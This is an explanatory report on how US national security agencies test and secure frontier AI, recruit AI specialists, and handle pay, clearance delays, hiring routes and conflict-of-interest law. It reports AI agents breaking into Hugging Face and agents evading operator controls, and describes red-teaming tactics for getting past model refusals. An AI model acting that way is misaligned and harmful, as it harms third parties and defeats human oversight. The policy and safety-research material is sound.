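# Hiring technologists and working with AI companies on AI safety in US national security agencies

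## What AI safety work do national security agencies do, and who does it?

AI safety work means testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, protecting them against theft and attack, and researching how to make them reliable and controllable. US defence, intelligence and nuclear agencies all take part in this work. Private companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and employ most of the people who know how such models behave. The agencies have classified knowledge of weapons and adversaries, which the companies mostly lack.

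One task of this sort is to check whether a new model would help a user design a nuclear weapon. A tester asks the model the questions that a would-be designer would have to answer. When the model refuses, the tester rewords the questions, splits them into harmless-looking pieces or presents them as part of a story. This is called red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. It takes AI skill, because a tester who stops at the first refusal will rate the model safer than it is. AI skill is of little use for judging the answers, because it may take a weapons scientist to tell whether a confident passage of physics is correct. Much of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is secret by law, and the graded results would probably have to be secret too, since they would show a would-be designer which answers are right.

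US officials classify information by the harm its release could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. They also put some information in compartments, which only named people may access. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, makes nuclear weapon design information classified as soon as it is created, without a decision by any official. A security clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear work, called Q and L. Engineers cannot apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the request. Even people with a clearance may see only the information their job requires.

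### Four kinds of work

The nuclear check is a case of *testing for dangerous capabilities*. Testers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what the user already knew. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a dangerous-capability test for chemistry called DualChem. Scale developed its 600 questions with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions about procedures that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. More troubling for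 safeguards, models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as dual-use, and whether they answered did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. These are the company's own figures, and a question set cannot show whether a novice could carry out the procedure in a lab. Scale's head of policy also argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely circulated ones, scoring higher on them than their real ability warrants.

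*Securing models and data centres* is closer to counter-intelligence. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and training another model on the replies, a method called distillation. Companies can harden their own networks, but intelligence agencies know more about which foreign services are trying to get in. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump listed ways the government might help, including sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises, helping to vet personnel, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres.

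Agencies also have to *assure the systems they use themselves*, because an analyst or commander might rely on a tool that fails or that an adversary has tampered with. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does signals intelligence and cybersecurity, has issued guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human prompting. It worked on the guidance with partners including the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and encouraged defence organisations in particular to adopt the safeguards.

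The last kind is *research on reliability and control*, which looks for methods that don't exist yet. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places fellows in federal offices, names the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as a likely home for work on robustness and control. Some control problems already need a practical response. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction in ways that undermine the operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The practices borrow from established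 methods for handling cyber incidents. They cover how to respond after an agent has evaded its controls, but the harder problem of building agents that stay within those controls is left to research.

### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It sets policy for what the White House calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Pentagon (the Department of War in the administration's usage), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies with a national security role. The policy has four pillars:

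- **Adoption:** agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they are to fit commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers to their missions, and may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially alter them without the government's knowledge and approval.
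- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Assurance covers four technical terms, which are reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. An image tool that reliably finds ships in clear weather is also robust if it still finds them in fog that its designers never planned for. Steerability means that people can shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues particular objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor what the system does and correct it, which operators need most when steering has failed.

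All four terms describe a system in use. A model could score well on all four definitions and still give a stranger bomb-making help through a public chatbot. The definition of steerability also leaves open whose objectives count. The clause against outside interference partly settles this in the government's favour, and it is enforceable. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) points out that agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on the four properties, but the memorandum itself provides no funding.

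NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. NSM-25 explicitly divided the work of testing frontier models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was to be the main point of contact for developers and to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and the ability of systems to act autonomously. The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risk, and other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields.

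Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, has no public equivalent of that scheme and does not mention the Commerce Department. The White House's *Fact Sheet* justifies the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the passages on civil liberties as lip service. The Small Wars Journal reading fits the text, except that NSPM-11 keeps some testing. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard test methods, but only for national security AI. The memorandum gives no agency the lead on testing what the public can do with a commercial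 model, though a classified annex may assign more than the open text shows.

A companion executive order of June 2026 covers part of the gap by addressing cyber capabilities. As Horizon explains, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a classified benchmark for the NSA's director to use in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework lets developers share models with the government before release. The White House completed the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it.

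### Who does what at the end of 2026

On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new term refers to the same technology, and the order did not by itself change anyone's duties.

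CAISI, part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), remains the civilian tester. In January, NIST (2026) described its job as facilitating testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, though it has still published other work, including the incident practices and the chemistry benchmark. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff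 to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

The NSA gained the most from the June documents. It can designate models, its AI security centre is to build the security partnerships with companies, and it works with CAISI on evaluations. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations instead. Their argument is partly about openness, since an intelligence agency can test models against real secrets but can publish little of what it finds.

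The Department of Energy has the nuclear expertise and owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Three of these, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the weapons complex of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. They have classified facilities and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the department's laboratories were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings. Biden gave the department the formal lead on nuclear risk, which lapsed with NSM-25, but no other agency could readily take over the work. If CAISI shrinks further, Horizon thinks the laboratories could plausibly take on some of CAISI's evaluations.

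At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and AI Office leads AI adoption, while DARPA and other offices under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering do and fund research. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. It has taken on new AI duties after losing about a third of its staff in a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, does no testing but runs Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for limited terms. Under NSPM-11, it must also start an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts.

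The Super Intelligence Force sits above these bodies. Trump announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), those it will consult include AI companies, infrastructure operators, public-interest groups and religious organisations. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its vice chairs as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and OPM's director Scott Kupor, who is in charge of federal hiring. The Force has 120 days to report on risks and standards, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its reported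 charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not "just sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves, MeriTalk reported.

How it would check them is still undecided. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer version of the AP story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that putting Clayton and Michael in charge treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can substitute for enforceable rules. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main contact with the Force and the coordinator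 of the department's AI cases.

### Public-interest technology and the two federal services

Efforts to bring technical people into such posts draw on an older movement called *public-interest technology*, the practice of bringing technical skill into government and civil society to serve the public. The name also covers the programmes that recruit and place people for this work. The movement's founders took the idea from public-interest law. Around 1970 the Ford Foundation, a large private grant-maker, began funding legal centres that represented people and causes that could not afford a lawyer. Law schools added clinics and fellowships, and young lawyers could eventually plan careers in the field. In the 2010s Ford and the think tank New America argued that engineers and data scientists needed a similar career path. They backed fellowships and, from 2019, a network of universities to teach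 the subject.

The analogy with public-interest law is loose in national security. A public-interest lawyer with a licence and a client can often sue the government from outside, but someone testing a model for nuclear risk needs a clearance, access to the model, and usually a job inside the national security system.

Most civilian federal jobs are in the *competitive service*. To fill one, an agency advertises it, rates applicants against common standards, gives veterans preference, and chooses from the best rated. The *excepted service* consists of jobs that Congress, the president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has exempted from that procedure so that agencies can hire under their own rules. One category, Schedule A, covers jobs for which the usual examination would be impracticable. The CIA and the NSA routinely hire through the excepted service. Most scientists at the nuclear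 weapons laboratories are in neither service, because they are employed by the contractors that run the laboratories, not by the federal government.

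## How large is the shortage of AI specialists, and what causes it?

There is no reliable count of the AI specialists that US national security agencies lack. The fullest description of the shortage is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), a joint study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It describes which experts the government would need in an AI crisis and where they work.

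O'Brien and colleagues interviewed current and former officials involved in AI policy and national security, consulted experts outside government, and searched public information. They looked only at US citizens, because non-citizens cannot normally hold a security clearance. They could not do a full headcount because companies are reluctant to disclose details of their in-house expertise, agencies often cannot see one another's expertise, and, according to interviewees, the government has no comprehensive database of cleared AI security specialists. They call any map of the outside experts a best guess. The study is therefore good evidence of where the skills are but weak evidence of the size of the shortage.

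### Eight kinds of expertise

The study sorts the people a crisis would require into eight categories:

- **Foundational research and safety engineering:** finding ways to understand and control AI systems, for instance by studying a model's internal workings.
- **Model evaluation and red teaming:** measuring what a model can do and, after an incident, reconstructing what it did.
- **Multi-agent interactions:** working out how several AI agents behave together, including whether they collude.
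- **Engineering and hardware:** monitoring models while they run, and rolling them back or shutting them down.
- **Adversarial defence:** protecting weights and removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on.
- **Application security and abuse prevention:** blocking jailbreaks, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads.
- **Data integrity and forensics:** tracing contaminated training data and spotting sensitive information in it.
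- **Systems safety and risk governance:** checking a model's security controls against US and international standards.

An appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, which covers hardening data centres and controlling access to weights.

O'Brien and colleagues matched these skills to seven imagined crises. In one, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and post them online, and the government needs evaluators and specialists in adversarial defence. In another, a foreign state has planted a backdoor in the AI system that protects the power grid, and the government needs people from six of the eight skill categories. Interviewees said that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, are extremely rare. One said that the cyber agencies have plenty of cyber talent but are acutely short of staff who can manage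 projects that combine AI and cybersecurity.

Most of these experts work outside government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and their teams often cover the full range of skills. Large technology companies have more US citizens in such roles. Universities are strong on theory, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR specialise in control research and model evaluation. The pool available to agencies for classified work is much smaller, because most people in the United States with PhD-level AI training were born abroad and many of them are not citizens.

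### Permanent posts and sudden crises

Agencies need permanent employees to test models, write guidance and oversee research. In a crisis they also need extra people within days or weeks, which is the problem O'Brien and colleagues studied. They argue that hiring hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably break federal pay limits. They also think people who stay at the frontier companies will have more current knowledge.

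OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. An agency helping with the response would have needed people who could, within days, read the agents' logs, work out how the agents had coordinated and confirm that they were contained. METR and Redwood produced outside reports on the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

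Low federal pay matters most for permanent posts, because specialists who help for only two weeks can sometimes keep their company salaries. Slow security clearance is a bigger problem in a crisis, unless the agency has cleared the specialists in advance.

### Pay

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers.

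Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, according to O'Brien and colleagues, while federal pay is limited to six. An agency that hires an outside expert as a consultant can pay no more than the base rate for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale, which was about $163,000 in 2025. A rarely used emergency authority allows only slightly more than $200,000. Paying ten people $1 million each would use up CAISI's entire $10 million budget.

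This comparison is with the best-paid people in the industry, and CAISI does not need ten people at that level. Federal salaries for technical specialists in general are also far below private offers, and the gap widens with seniority, but the study does not quantify it. Early-stage start-ups and nonprofits pay less than the frontier companies, so recruiting from them should be easier, though start-ups often make up some of the difference with shares. Company jobs also have attractions besides pay. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that many researchers want to work directly on the newest models and prefer employers that make decisions quickly.

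### Time to hire and time to clear

The usual estimate for filling an ordinary federal vacancy is about 100 days, and technical posts tend to take longer. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, by Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot for rebuilding.tech, estimates that critical technical roles take six to nine months to fill in many cases, compared with weeks at a technology company. Zwetsloot runs Horizon, whose fellowships give it an interest in easier hiring, but the surge study also found long delays, with even the expedited routes routinely taking three to six months.

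These estimates do not all cover the same interval. O'Brien and colleagues generally measure the time until the agency makes an offer, but their figure for people on loan from universities and nonprofits runs from the first paperwork to the first day at work. One expert told them that direct hiring, in which an agency skips the usual rating and ranking of applicants, can in rare cases take only several days, not counting the security clearance.

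A Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information takes at least six months and often a year or more, according to unofficial estimates in the surge study. Investigators spend much of that time interviewing the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours, employers and colleagues. If the investigation starts only after a job offer, a specialist could easily wait nine to eighteen months from application to full access. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000.

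Changing agencies can also cause delays, because an employee who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept it. Interim clearances can save several months at some agencies, but others restrict holders so tightly that they have little useful work to do. Experts also told O'Brien and colleagues that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use while others discount it after a few years, and that strict rules put off some applicants from Silicon Valley.

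In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA had already found these people and wanted to employ them, so the delay came from a clearance backlog rather than a lack of candidates. However, its acting director was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, and few of the 250 may be AI specialists.

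### Who judges technical skill?

Human resources staff with no background in the subject are the first to evaluate candidates for 90% of open federal positions, according to rebuilding.tech. Applicants rate their own abilities on a questionnaire, and nobody checks the ratings. The staff then compare each résumé with the wording of the advertisement. After applying veterans' preference, they pass three résumés to the hiring manager, who has to start again if none is suitable. Only 51% of the jobs advertised on the government's recruitment site lead to a hire.

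Under this procedure, an engineer who describes her work in the industry's vocabulary can lose out to someone who has copied the job advertisement. In two pilots, the Departments of Health and Human Services and the Interior had subject experts assess applicants instead. The share of qualified people among those reaching hiring managers rose from zero to 52%, and the Interior Department's average selection time fell from 45 days to 16. Two pilots are limited evidence, but they suggest that agencies experience a shortage partly because they fail to recognise good candidates who have already applied.

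One CAISI vacancy shows how poorly screening criteria can match the work. The duties of CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* include running machine-learning experiments and evaluating AI agents in fields relevant to national security. The basic requirement, which a good office network administrator could meet, is experience in information technology that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. CAISI may test for more at later stages, and it did avoid the title "IT Specialist", which Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot single out as one technologists would not recognise as an AI job.

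The notice also cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as grounds for direct hiring. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a severe shortage is one of the conditions under which the Office of Personnel Management can let agencies hire this way. The phrase is a legal justification and doesn't show how many qualified people applied.

O'Brien and colleagues found that hiring teams relying on advanced degrees or long résumés can overlook independent researchers who have done useful AI security work with only a bachelor's degree. Federal hiring teams are also often understaffed, and because the government has long tended to outsource its software work, it has fewer employees who can judge an AI engineer's skills.

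### The Pentagon's missing count

The Pentagon does not know which of its employees have AI skills or which of its posts need them. O'Brien and colleagues write that a December 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found significant problems in identifying the state of the department's AI workforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, published in 2026, repeats the finding and adds that talent reviews have consistently identified a shortage of technical AI staff. The group lobbies for its own remedies, including a separate pay system for AI specialists.

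Earlier reviews disagreed about the shortage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, reported an alarming deficit of AI talent in defence and intelligence, and attributed part of it to private salaries and slow clearances. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the Department of Defense already had people with AI-relevant skills in both the armed forces and the civilian workforce, but had trouble finding and using them because its branches organise their workforces inconsistently. If the researchers were right, a proper inventory would identify some of the missing staff at little cost. Neither review is recent enough to show how large the shortage is in 2026 or what causes it.

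Even an accurate inventory would not measure the shortage in safety work. A person who builds a maintenance-forecasting tool counts as AI talent, but may never have tried to elicit unsafe behaviour from a frontier model. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the draft House defence bill for fiscal 2027 would improve the skills of people who buy and oversee AI but do little to recruit the technical staff who build it. The bill would require people in critical acquisition roles to demonstrate their proficiency, including digital and AI literacy, and would stop the Pentagon from accepting completed courses as sufficient proof.

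### Staffing by office

The published figures for individual offices are incomplete. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Some staff have since left, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. That would be a large loss for such a small office.

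| Office | Published evidence on staffing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Slightly over 20 in late 2025; departures since | O'Brien and colleagues; Associated Press |
| NSA's AI security centre | No public figure | O'Brien and colleagues |
| CISA | Lost about a third of all staff in a year; about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 | Horizon; DiMolfetta |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | A few dozen in June 2026, after some AI-focused staff had left | Horizon |
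| Homeland Security's AI Corps | About 50 hired in 2024; a number have since left | O'Brien and colleagues |
| DARPA, the Chief Digital and AI Office and the national laboratories | No precise public figures for AI security staff | O'Brien and colleagues |

The CISA figure covers the whole agency, so it does not show how many AI specialists left. Government policy did cause part of the shortage, since CISA is now rebuilding after reductions in 2025. The administration also imposed a hiring freeze that year, with exemptions for national security and public safety. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, may also put off recruits. Some researchers at frontier companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored, citing its reputation for bureaucracy and their own objections to its work.

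### Is the limit really people?

Some of the trouble at CAISI is a lack of money. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a think tank, puts the current operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for the work the administration has assigned. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because he could not yet say what CAISI would require. These estimates differ too much to show how many more people the centre needs.

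More staff would not fix CAISI's lack of authority. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 26 June 2026) cites reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are accurate, a larger team would still have been unable to publish what it found. CAISI's access is also limited, because its evaluators depend on what companies choose to share.

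Computing power is also a constraint, at least for classified work. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a "compute roadmap" to ensure national security agencies can run advanced AI. According to Horizon, the Energy Department is to support the plan by commissioning new high-security computing facilities and a test range. The NSA and US Cyber Command are separately studying how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Until those models run there, evaluators with security clearances may be unable to test them with classified information.

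The government may also already have access to much of the skill it needs through people who are not on its payroll. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that understaffing is less acute at the national laboratories, which have more expertise than outsiders generally realise. The laboratories have supercomputers and, through a partnership, access to some of OpenAI's models. Outside the national laboratories, federally funded research centres such as MITRE, RAND and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory work on red teaming, the security of model weights and tools for the military. These centres already have government contracts and many cleared US citizens, and O'Brien and colleagues rate them the easiest source of help in the near term. Companies also contribute, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test for CAISI.

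The government can get help from laboratories, research centres and contractors, but the same evidence shows that this help is limited. The interviewee who praised the laboratories also described trouble recruiting, and O'Brien and colleagues judge that the research centres cannot supply enough people on their own. Existing technology contracts mostly cover routine work such as modernising computer systems. Choosing a vendor for a new contract can take up to two years, although an agency with a suitable contract in place can order work under it within weeks.

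Contractors cannot replace permanent staff entirely, because federal rules allow only government officials to make decisions that involve discretion on the government's behalf. Under White House budget guidance, agencies should also keep enough in-house expertise to evaluate contractors' work and develop alternatives. An agency with no experienced evaluators could pay a contractor to test a frontier model, but it would have to trust the contractor's results.

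## By what routes can someone from an AI company enter an agency, and what conflict-of-interest rules apply?

A specialist from an AI company can work for a US agency as a federal employee, on loan from an employer, as a military reservist or under a contract. The statutes governing these routes differ on who can come, how long they can stay and who pays them. Criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to nearly everyone except contractors, and are hard to comply with for someone who owns part of an AI company and plans to return to it.

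### Federal appointments

With *direct hire*, an agency can choose any qualified applicant without rating and ranking candidates or giving veterans preference. OPM can allow this when there is a critical hiring need or a shortage of candidates. The recruit joins the competitive service, often permanently, and receives General Schedule pay, which could not exceed $195,200 in 2025 even in the most expensive cities. Regular federal employees may not accept an outside salary for their government work, so in practice the recruit has to leave the company.

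*Schedule A* is a set of separate hiring authorities. O'Brien and colleagues identify four that agencies could use to hire AI specialists. An agency with a "critical hiring need" can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once for another 30. The other three cover technical experts who consult occasionally, university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and people on fellowships or industry exchange programmes for up to four years. The agency pays the full salary. OPM can create more categories without going to Congress. Tech Force also hires through Schedule A.

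Agencies can appoint *experts and consultants* from any employer, including an AI company, under section 3109 of title 5, the part of the US Code on government employees. Appointees can give up their government pay and keep their company salary, so they may cost the agency almost nothing. An appointee with no fixed schedule can stay indefinitely, but one who works more than 1,040 hours a year (half of full time) normally has to leave after two years.

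The main drawback is that experts and consultants are not allowed to do the work of the agency's regular employees or cover for staff shortages. A centre that already employs model testers would therefore have to define a different job for the newcomer. Agencies review each appointment for compliance with these limits, and auditors check too. O'Brien and colleagues cite an audit of the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021 and no documented process for finding them.

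The Pentagon has two authorities that allow higher pay. Under section 9903 of title 5, it can appoint *highly qualified experts* from outside the civil service and the armed forces for up to five years, with a possible sixth. Their salary and additional payments together may not exceed the vice president's official salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025. Section 4092 of title 10 lets DARPA hire eminent scientists and engineers for four years, with a possible two more, and Congress has extended versions of this authority to several other defence organisations. DARPA's director can designate five posts with salaries of up to 150% of the top cabinet-level rate, or about $376,000 in 2025. That is far below the seven-figure pay of leading researchers at frontier companies.

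*Special government employee* is a legal status that an agency can give to someone it has hired by another route. Before the person starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that the work will take no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. An agency may give the status to any number of people. Special government employees face somewhat lighter ethics rules than regular staff, and they can collect a company salary for days they work for the government, even if the government also pays them.

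### Loans, exchanges and reserve commissions

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone from another institution for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more. The agency and the institution can divide the cost however they like. For example, a university could pay the whole salary, with its own money or a foundation's. The borrowed person can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees.

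Employees of for-profit companies are not eligible for exchanges under the 1970 act, which Congress wrote for state and local governments and universities and later extended to certain nonprofits. Federally funded research centres also qualify. Anthropic does not, because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI combines a nonprofit with a for-profit business, and O'Brien and colleagues think its eligibility is unclear and may depend on which part employs the person. Independent researchers are also ineligible, because they have no employer to lend them out.

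An eligible institution can send only someone who has worked there for at least 90 days. The agency must also certify a new nonprofit before signing, which it can do only once the nonprofit has a particular candidate. The certification is permanent, and other agencies can generally rely on it. Either side can end the loan at any time, which is a weakness in a crisis because a university might recall its expert when its own need is greatest.

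Congress created a separate *public-private talent exchange* for the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017. Under section 1599g of title 10, a company employee can serve for three months to two years, and renewals can bring the total to four years. The company keeps paying her and may not charge the cost to the government through its federal contracts. The law treats her as a Pentagon employee for conflict-of-interest purposes and bars her from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information of commercial value to her employer. Legislation for fiscal 2020 created a similar exchange for the intelligence agencies, in which employees can move in both directions.

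A *reserve commission* makes the specialist a part-time military officer. On 13 June 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab who had previously led research at OpenAI. The Army wanted senior advice on technology and expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year, partly remotely. That is about three working weeks, which is enough time to advise generals but not to run a programme of model tests.

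Such officers can also have close ties to companies the Pentagon pays. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing does not show that Weil influenced the agreement, and the Army said the officers would stay out of matters involving their employers. Reserve officers on active duty solely for training count as special government employees, so the main criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers them during that service.

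### Contracts agreed in advance

An agency can also contract for a specialist's time while she stays on the company's payroll. The Federal Emergency Management Agency does something similar for disasters, awarding contracts in advance and placing orders when it needs help. For AI, an agency could sign indefinite-delivery contracts with several companies or nonprofits, get security clearances for their specialists, and pay only for the hours they work.

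The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security can avoid much of ordinary procurement law by signing an *other transaction agreement*. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, does not have this authority. These agreements are for research and prototypes, so an agency probably could not use one just to borrow testers. Developing a new method of testing models would be a better fit.

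The criminal rules on employees' personal holdings generally do not apply to a contractor's staff, but the company itself must still address organisational conflicts of interest. Federal acquisition rules require safeguards before an agency lets a firm evaluate its own products or a competitor's. A frontier AI company that tests frontier models for the government would nearly always be doing one or the other, so independent evaluators such as METR are easier to hire for this work.

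| Route | Who is eligible | Length | Who pays, and 2025 ceiling | Usual delay, before any clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Any qualified applicant | Permanent or fixed term | Agency; $195,200 | Usually months; days in rare cases |
| Schedule A | Varies; most categories are open to company staff | 60 days a year to four years | Agency; General Schedule | Weeks or months |
| Expert or consultant | Recognised experts from any employer | Indefinite if on call; two years if above half time | Agency, up to about $163,000; or the company, if the expert waives government pay | Potentially short, but reviews of the role add time |
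| Highly qualified expert | People outside the civil service and armed forces | Five years, plus one | Pentagon; about $290,000 in total | Varies by office |
| DARPA-style appointment | Eminent scientists and engineers | Four years, plus two | Agency; about $376,000 for five DARPA posts, less for others | Varies by office |
| IPA assignment | Staff of governments, universities, research centres and eligible nonprofits | Two years, plus two | Negotiable; no fixed ceiling on the lender's share | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
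| Pentagon talent exchange | Employees of private companies | Three months to two years; four in total | Company; its normal salary | Depends on the agreement with the company |
| Intelligence talent exchange | Employees of private companies | Temporary, under an agreement | Normally the company | Depends on the agreement with the company |
| Reserve commission | People who meet military standards | Part-time, open-ended | Military; pay for the rank | Varies by service |
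| Advance contract | The contractor's staff | Life of the contract | Agency pays the contractor a negotiated rate | Weeks per order; months or more to set up |

### What the criminal statutes forbid

Section 208 of title 18, the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for a current government employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on her financial interests. The interests of her spouse, minor children and outside employer count as hers, as do those of any organisation with which she is negotiating or has arranged future employment. Giving advice or a recommendation can be enough to break the law, even if someone else makes the final decision. The maximum prison term is one year, or five if she acted wilfully.

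A "particular matter" concerns specific parties or a small, identifiable group. A safety evaluation of one company's model is one, and a rule written for the few developers of frontier models probably is too, but a broad policy on AI in the whole economy is not.

Whether the effect is direct and predictable depends on what the agency does with the work. If a test determines whether the Pentagon can buy a model, the developer's revenue is clearly at stake. An experiment on a general method for monitoring AI agents might have no predictable effect on any company. A safety researcher could therefore have a serious conflict on one of a centre's projects and none on another.

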